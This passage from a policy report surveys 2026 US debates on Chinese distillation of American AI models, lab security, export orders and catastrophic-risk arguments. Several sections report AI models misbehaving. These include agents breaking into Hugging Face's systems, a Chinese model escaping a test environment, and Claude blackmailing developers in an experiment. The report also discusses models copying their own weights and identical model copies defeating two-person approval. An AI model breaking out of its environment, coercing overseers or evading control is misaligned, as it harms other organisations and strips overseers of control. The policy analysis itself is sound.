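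A company could also be wrongly accused. The evidence would come largely from American labs that compete with the accused companies, and the passage on the public list gives those companies no hearing. The passage also bars the State Department from publishing a lab's confidential information without permission, so the public could see a company's name without seeing the evidence, as happened in July when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5.

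### Warning a competitor

Labs can also act against copying without waiting for government penalties. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked copying through the Frontier Model Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). A reseller that loses its accounts at one lab can open new ones at another. If the first lab shares the payment details, internet addresses and query patterns it found, the second can look for them in its own logs.

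Sharing the same information could get the companies into legal trouble. American antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another, because companies that know each other's customers and prices can stop competing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law, but they excluded information that reveals business details or affects prices. Records of what each customer asks, and how much, might fall under that exclusion. FDD, a Washington research institute focused on national security, says this has made the labs cautious.

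The Trump administration's Action Plan proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies could share information about threats with one another and the government. In February 2026 a senior official at CISA said there was no timeline for setting it up. FDD wants the antitrust agencies to update their 2014 opinion and Congress to amend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information so that it clearly covers AI companies.

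On 23 July two senators and two representatives, evenly split between the parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let labs share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. The sponsors described its purpose differently. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it as a defence against "espionage by Communist China and other serious national security threats". The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) also starts with distillation, but adds "other frontier AI risks" and lists security researchers among those the bill would help. Under the broader description, a lab could warn its competitors about a new way of getting models to help with weapons, whoever had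 discovered it.

Because of that wider use, information sharing is the anti-copying measure most useful to people who fear catastrophe. Toner advised senators to favour measures that also help against other threats, and recommended information sharing for this reason. She warned that some defences against distillation could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from more important threats. She also insisted that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand AI's risks.

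Customers bear most of the risk when labs share warnings about suspected copying. A company that one lab wrongly suspects can buy from another today, but if the leading labs act on the same warnings, it may lose access to all of them. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent that kind of joint refusal, so the case for exempting shared evidence is stronger than the case for exempting agreements on whom to ban. Sharing warnings may also catch fewer copiers than its supporters hope. A lab earns revenue from every customer it keeps and bears little of the loss when that customer copies a competitor's model, so it has some reason to act slowly on its competitors' warnings.

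### Open models in return for legal protection

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, would require labs that use the antitrust exemption to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are infrequent and unpredictable. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

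This would spread the benefits more widely than H.R. 8283 does, because the labs would get legal protection and start-ups, universities and hospitals would get models they could run themselves. The evaluation, which Model A could pass but Model B should not, would also set a level of danger at which a model could not be released. The Action Plan supported open models without setting such a limit.

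Models that are good enough to compete with China's but safe enough to publish are hard to find, and the Manhattan Institute itself calls the range narrow. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, so American labs would have to publish models roughly that recent to match them. But Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 because of what hackers could do with it. Five to seven months later, an open model with the same abilities would be competitive in hacking and should still fail the evaluation. The range is probably much wider in less dangerous subjects, such as translation or customer service.

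Labs might also refuse the bargain. They began sharing information in April without an exemption, so they would gain only the additional sharing that the law now discourages, and they would give up income from closed models. They would have even less reason to agree if Congress passed the Schiff and Banks bill, which seems to let them cooperate without requiring open releases.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Their 12 recommendations include sharing threat information, penalizing "illicit extraction" and starting a national initiative to build American open-weight models. The initiative would provide public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier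 models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Lawful access for training amounts to authorised distillation. The committees therefore object to who copies and whether they have permission, since they want American developers to learn from the same models that they would bar Chinese labs from copying. Lawful access would help smaller American developers but somewhat hurt the frontier labs, whose models would be used to train cheaper competitors. Chinese labs could also download the resulting open models and train on them without opening fraudulent accounts. Supporters would have to argue that winning back users justifies giving Chinese labs this indirect access.

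Uren thinks the government should support American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models, mainly because companies will otherwise keep choosing the cheap Chinese ones. He notes that in August 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He finds the joint report vague about the security risks of these models.

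Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two committees also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans would protect AI users from Chinese influence and sabotage. They would also help American labs by removing competitors from a large market, but they would not stop anyone from copying a model.

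### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department went furthest in restricting access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. A group of senators later said officials had described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards.

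The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. The company and the department negotiated in private over the next eighteen days. On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. Users regained access the next day. OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

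The order fits neither argument well. Protecting the lead over China gives little reason to exclude British or Canadian users, and preventing mass harm would require covering Americans too, since a criminal in Ohio can use the same jailbreak as one in Moscow. The most likely explanation is that the department has strong legal powers over exports, and American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Officials who wanted to act quickly may have used those powers, which distinguish people by nationality.

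The order hurt Anthropic's customers, including the Americans it was presumably meant to protect. It also hurt the company's foreign staff, who lost access to models they might have been helping to build or repair. If the jailbreak was serious, shutting down the whole service protected the public while Anthropic dealt with the problem, but the department had not ordered that shutdown.

On 3 August five Democratic senators objected in a letter published by Senator Adam Schiff's office. They accepted that officials might have been responding to a real danger, and complained mostly about the process, which they called ad hoc and unpredictable. They argued that developers who can't predict a restriction may delay releases, customers may avoid building on American models, and allies may doubt that the models will be available when needed, all of which would help Chinese competitors.

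The senators asked nine questions, including which standards and legal powers the administration was using, which agencies made the decisions, and whether an affected company would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an ability that creates unacceptable risk. In that question they were requesting something like a capability threshold, though they justified it largely by the need to stay ahead of China. They wanted Congress to write the rules into law.

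Besides complaining that the government had done too much, the senators criticised it for being passive when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, as CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports. The offices that received the letter did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

### Customers with a parent company in China

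After the June order, the government again let each lab decide whom to serve. The Atlantic Council argues that this approach was already failing by late July. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law didn't stop their foreign subsidiaries from buying the services.

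The labs' own rules differ. Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong if they accept a ban on distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections, and in June it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic limits access in both China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries. A customer refused by one lab can try another, so a stricter lab loses revenue without necessarily keeping the customer from getting a capable model.

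The Atlantic Council compares the problem with the trade in spyware, software for secretly monitoring phones and computers. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to an existing arrangement for controlling exports of weapons and related technology. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so companies moved. When export controls restricted the Israeli company QuaDream, for example, it set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. AI customers can do the same more easily, because they need only a company registration and an account.

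The proposed remedy is to trace who owns and controls a customer. Labs and resellers would collect ownership information along the whole chain of sales, and the government would track officers and owners of restricted companies who reappear at new ones. The Atlantic Council also wants investment screening to cover offensive AI and wants allies to adopt similar rules. H.R. 8283 moves slightly in this direction by covering resellers and affiliates that share ownership with an offender.

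Such checks are fairer than the June order. They depend on a person's role in a restricted company, so a Chinese researcher at a Canadian hospital would not lose access because of nationality. But they are expensive, and the paperwork would be hardest for honest small customers. They also work poorly against people who lie. The campaigns that Anthropic described used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a reseller that invents customers can also invent their owners. Ownership rules work best for large companies that buy openly through subsidiaries.

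### Copies without safeguards

Supporters say these measures protect more than company profits. When the two House committees began their investigation, they warned that Chinese labs might be repackaging American AI capabilities in cheaper systems "without the same safety protections", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Anthropic had given a similar warning about distilled models in February. If the warning is right, measures against copying would reduce the chance of mass harm, so the catastrophic-risk argument would support them.

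There is good evidence that some Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. In a 2025 CAISI evaluation cited by the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. The danger has also grown. According to the joint House report, an American lab found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees added that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

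This evidence doesn't show that copying caused the weakness. In the CAISI evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model did, so an open model need not be easy to subvert. The small safety test of Moonshot's K3 suggested that a lab accused of copying can still train in safeguards. A Chinese lab that did all its own research could also release a model without them. Preventing distillation would only delay when a lab that omits safeguards could release a model with dangerous abilities, and the length of the delay would depend on how much distillation helps.

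The administration's voluntary safety review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that American companies use, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. CAISI does test some Chinese models separately. But a government concerned mainly about missing safeguards would examine the models that lack them, so the exclusion makes it hard to accept public safety as the administration's main reason for measures against copying.

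George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, makes a different safety argument, based on gaining time. In October he and the Republican Pat Harrigan introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, Whitesides said that every month the United States keeps China from stealing its progress "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Hansen likewise supports H.R. 8283 because it would give American companies time to develop AI safely.

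This is Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead provides a margin for safety, applied to distillation, and it has the same weakness, because H.R. 8283 doesn't require any lab to spend the extra months on safety. Hansen begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which American models carried out during a test at an American company. Stopping Chinese distillation would not have prevented it. The argument would be much stronger for a law that combined protection against copying with safety duties for the companies it protects, as the Manhattan Institute's trade does in a limited way by testing models before release.

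### Beijing's plans to protect its own models

China's government, which rejects the accusations of copying, has begun to consider protections for its own models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's most advanced models. The officials were also considering using the national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. In April, regulators had stopped Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion.

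The reports describe only discussions, and Chinese labs have continued to publish powerful models since. If Beijing did impose limits, its reasons might resemble Washington's. Zafar mentions worries about what Mythos could do to Chinese computer systems, as well as the tightening of American controls. China also has more to protect now that its labs have caught up in some areas.

American officials would disagree about the consequences, depending on which argument they accept. Companies such as Airbnb that rely on Chinese models could lose access to the newest ones, a danger of dependence that the joint House report warns about. American open-weight developers would face less competition, but American labs would have fewer free Chinese models to learn from. Someone worried about mass harm would have reason to welcome the restrictions, because it is harder for a criminal to obtain a dangerous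 model that Alibaba keeps on its own well-guarded servers than one that anybody can download.

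## Where the catastrophic-risk argument survived or came back

While officials in Washington were making China the main reason to secure AI labs, the labs' own safety policies, state laws and the European Union's code of practice continued to justify security as protection against mass harm. In 2026 concern about mass harm also returned to the debate in Washington, partly because of what American models had done.

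### Company safety policies

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it supported American "dominance" in AI. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter protection for the model's weights, and gave a different reason for protecting them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the measures make its models "harder to use for catastrophic harm".

The protections are required once a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not rule it out, and some outside testers said the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

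The security measures were meant to stop thieves who don't work for a state. They included two-party authorisation, which Anthropic had recommended in 2023, and limits on how fast data can leave its network. The limits work because model weights are very large files. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need about 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, which gives security staff more time to notice.

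This policy makes sense only if the reason for guarding weights is what a criminal or terrorist could do with them. Anthropic does not claim that the protections would stop Chinese intelligence agencies, the thieves an official worried about China would fear most. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold, even though that decision would not make the model any less useful to a Chinese competitor.

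Other companies followed similar reasoning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 11 of the 12 companies that had published such policies by December 2025 included security for model weights. Nine of the 11 also set capability thresholds. The dangers they listed were mostly help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The 11 included G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, which have no American lead to protect.

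These policies are promises that a company can rewrite. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

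The danger of theft is still a reason for Anthropic to improve its security, but poor security is now much less likely to stop it from training a more dangerous model. The condition also resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety, though here the competitor could be another American company. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic said that it was investing in stronger protections and that it didn't think any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

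### State laws and the European code

California turned part of this voluntary practice into law in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", as METR quotes the law. The law defines that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

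The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from being changed or taken by insiders or outsiders. The law does not prescribe a level of protection, so a company that promises little security need do little to comply. But the company must publish its approach, which no federal rule has required since Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version defined the harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It called for developers to have cybersecurity protections that would reduce the risk of such harm from unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

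The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risk", which includes help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories promise enough security to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. They also have to state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop.

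In line with this reasoning, the code exempts a company from the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, because stealing it would give a criminal nothing new. Model B, the dangerous model in the earlier example, would not be exempt, because the equally capable Chinese model is unpublished.

Where people wrote these texts probably matters as much as what they believed. California's legislators are responsible for their residents' safety and have little power over relations with China, and European officials have no American lead to defend. The reasons changed in one capital, Washington, although it has the NSA and the power to control exports.

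### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI, two months after Anthropic had withheld Mythos for fear of hackers. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The answers to the five questions are mixed.

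| Question | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| What harm do the authors fear? | Cyberattacks with advanced AI, and theft of American intellectual property |
| From whom? | "Adversaries" and criminals |
| To which asset? | Computer systems of agencies and essential services, intellectual property, and models shared with the government |
| What do they ask for? | Voluntary testing before release, stronger cyber defences, and prosecutions |
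| Whom would it protect? | Agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities, as well as AI companies |

Trump opened the order with competition, promising to enhance "our global AI dominance" and protect American ingenuity from theft. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the accompanying fact sheet, also lists continued global leadership as an aim. But the order's main mechanism depends on how dangerous a model is. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model nine months ahead of China's would presumably not qualify if it were no help to hackers.

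The developer of a model that might qualify can take part in three steps.

1. It asks the government to determine whether a model under development is covered.
2. It gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

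Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or approval. But lawyers in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* thought participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because declining could damage a company's reputation and attract official scrutiny. Ten days later, the June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models made such scrutiny more plausible.

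Biden's 2023 order covered three dangerous abilities, but Trump's test covers only one of them, cyberattacks. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked the government to add biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and the ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien also wanted the test to cover models that a lab never intends to release.

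Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. The headline of Cameron (2026), *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, presents the change as drastic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes more continuity, with the government still relying on voluntary tests and moving from AI safety towards AI security. The second reading better fits the reasons given for protecting labs, because the order's only stated reason for preventing the theft of AI is to protect American ingenuity and property. The new element is that officials want to see a dangerous American model before other people can use it, out of concern about misuse by anyone.

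### Who guards a model the government is testing

When a lab shares an unreleased model with the government, government staff could steal it. The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". Most earlier proposals asked labs to guard against their own employees, but this condition also covers officials and contractors.

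In Nevo's example of 50 lab employees, the chance that at least one would be willing to steal the model file was about 64%. If 30 government testers could also read the file, and each had a 1% chance of being willing to steal it, half that of a lab employee, the total would rise to about 73%. These figures are invented, and the added risk would largely disappear if officials tested the model through the developer's servers and never held the file.

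The order leaves open which of these would happen. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reads it as giving the federal government a pre-release copy, but the order requires only "access". The order also leaves the specific safeguards for weights to be decided later. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

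Trump gave agencies a more direct role in lab security three days later, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told the defence and energy departments, the intelligence director and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing and technical help. In the same memorandum, he asked that AI systems adopted by national security agencies be "steerable, and controllable", a requirement that reflects the fear of losing control of a model.

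The agencies had until 1 August to produce the test and the voluntary framework. On 4 August Senator Warner's office complained in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that basic questions about the order's implementation remained.

### When the intruder is the model

During 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own) belonging to American labs reached outside organisations' computer systems without permission.

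These incidents added a harm that the competition argument doesn't cover, because that argument is about a rival gaining from what it takes. When a lab's own model breaks into another company, China gains nothing and the American lead doesn't change, but the company has still been harmed. If a model copied its weights to an outside server, the lab would lose control of it even though nobody had stolen it. Preventing either protects other companies and the public, in any country, from the lab.

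Many of the same defences work against both outside thieves and a model trying to copy itself out, as Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024. A limit on outgoing data, for instance, slows the copying of weights regardless of who started it. Other defences need to change. Two-person control relies on the two people being independent, but two copies of the same model approving each other's requests would probably share any flaw that made one of them misbehave. If the model had a 2% chance of approving a harmful request, two independent approvers with the same error rate would both approve it 0.04% of the time, but two identical copies could do so 2% of the time, no better than one. A lab would need a person or a quite different system as the second approver.

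Members of Congress had discussed loss of control before these incidents. The House Select Committee on China gave its hearing of 25 June 2025 a title about competition, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. But members asked about automated AI research and an experiment in which Claude blackmailed its developers, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

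The incidents made the subject more urgent. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were "losing control of the AI technology" they were developing, Common Dreams reported. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions in September, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) connected the questions with growing concern in Washington about AI programs escaping human control. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported that House Democrats circulated a letter that month by Yassamin Ansari asking Trump to lead an international effort to set rules for AI.

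### Khanna's letters

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, gave the most complete response. On 30 September he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their models' weights, and for details of their defences. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he warned in a single sentence that if a hostile non-state group stole the weights of an advanced model, it could endanger all of humanity, and that if China stole them, it could wipe out the American lead with one click.

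Khanna's sentence ties the catastrophic-risk argument to theft by terrorists and criminals, who threaten everyone, and the competition argument to theft by China, which threatens the U.S. lead. It explains why labs need protection from both more clearly than most earlier proposals did, but the division is too neat. A model stolen by China could reach criminals if a Chinese lab guarded it badly or published something built from it. The division also leaves out models that escape on their own, a danger Khanna addressed in other letters.

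That same week he wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, asking whether they were developing AI that could improve itself, could shut down a system that escaped control, and would accept independent inspections. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he wrote, as quoted in IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. He also asked the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to assess how well the United States could respond if an advanced system escaped control, and how Xi Jinping and the Communist Party understood catastrophic risks. The three Chinese companies had ignored his earlier request to join American labs in slowing development.

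In August, Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department about its testing body, CAISI, whose head had resigned in July. Khanna (2026), in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, cited an American and British test in which the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". He added that K3 had escaped a testing environment that month.

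Khanna's main proposal is a treaty between the United States and China that would ban AI that repeatedly improves itself and require safeguards against biological and nuclear misuse. In CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), he said inspectors could check data centres to see whether a company was training a model or only running one. Such a treaty would conflict somewhat with lab security, because it would give outside inspectors access to sensitive sites. The conflict would be smaller if they measured how a data centre's chips were being used and never saw the weights or the training methods. Khanna thought an agreement unlikely in the near future, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*.

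In the CBS interview he also made the unusual argument that Chinese labs' distillation of American models is "one reason, frankly, to regulate American models", since some of the safeguards would then protect the world. This assumes that safeguards pass from the original model to the distilled copy, which Anthropic had thought unlikely in February. The government test of K3 that he cited in August is also evidence against this assumption. Since the copying lab chooses how to train its model, American regulation is an uncertain way of making Chinese models safe.

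### The administration's reply

Trump has repeatedly played down warnings of this kind. According to Alper, he stresses keeping the American edge over China and describes the Justice Department as an existing safeguard. On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, he wrote that "superintelligence" would be a major topic and that both he and China wanted to leave it exactly as it was.

Prosecution is a good response to some of the danger. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter a criminal who uses a stolen model, if the police can find him, but it would deter a suicidal terrorist or a foreign intelligence service much less. It also works poorly against a model that breaks in by itself. The order's instruction covers "anyone who utilizes AI" for illegal access, and hacking laws generally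 require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a company that had not meant its agent to leave its test environment.

The administration did accept that danger in a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on controls and audits. Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that this change imposes no duties on companies.

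The companies and officials met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also announce how they plan to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The administration can't enforce this commitment, which concerns what a lab's own models might do to other people and would matter just as much if China had no AI industry.

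### October to December 2026

Competition remained the main theme in the House. On 20 November the House Select Committee on China announced its joint report on Chinese open-weight models under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

Two weeks later, a discovery about encryption strengthened both arguments. On 2 December the government disclosed that AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that they posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret.

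Anyone who stole such a model might be able to find the weaknesses again. A criminal could use them to attack banks, and a foreign intelligence service could read messages it had stored for years. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. Securing a lab protects against this only for a time. The two companies pointed out that labs outside the United States are also doing research. They recommended that everyone move quickly to newer encryption without these weaknesses, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

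The discovery also renewed doubts about whether the labs could keep such models safe. The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 appeared soon afterwards. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who had studied the companies' security, argued in the report that the labs would need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government, as Gupta recounts. Anne Neuberger, who had spoken of briefing the labs on cybersecurity as a White House adviser in 2023, now said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".
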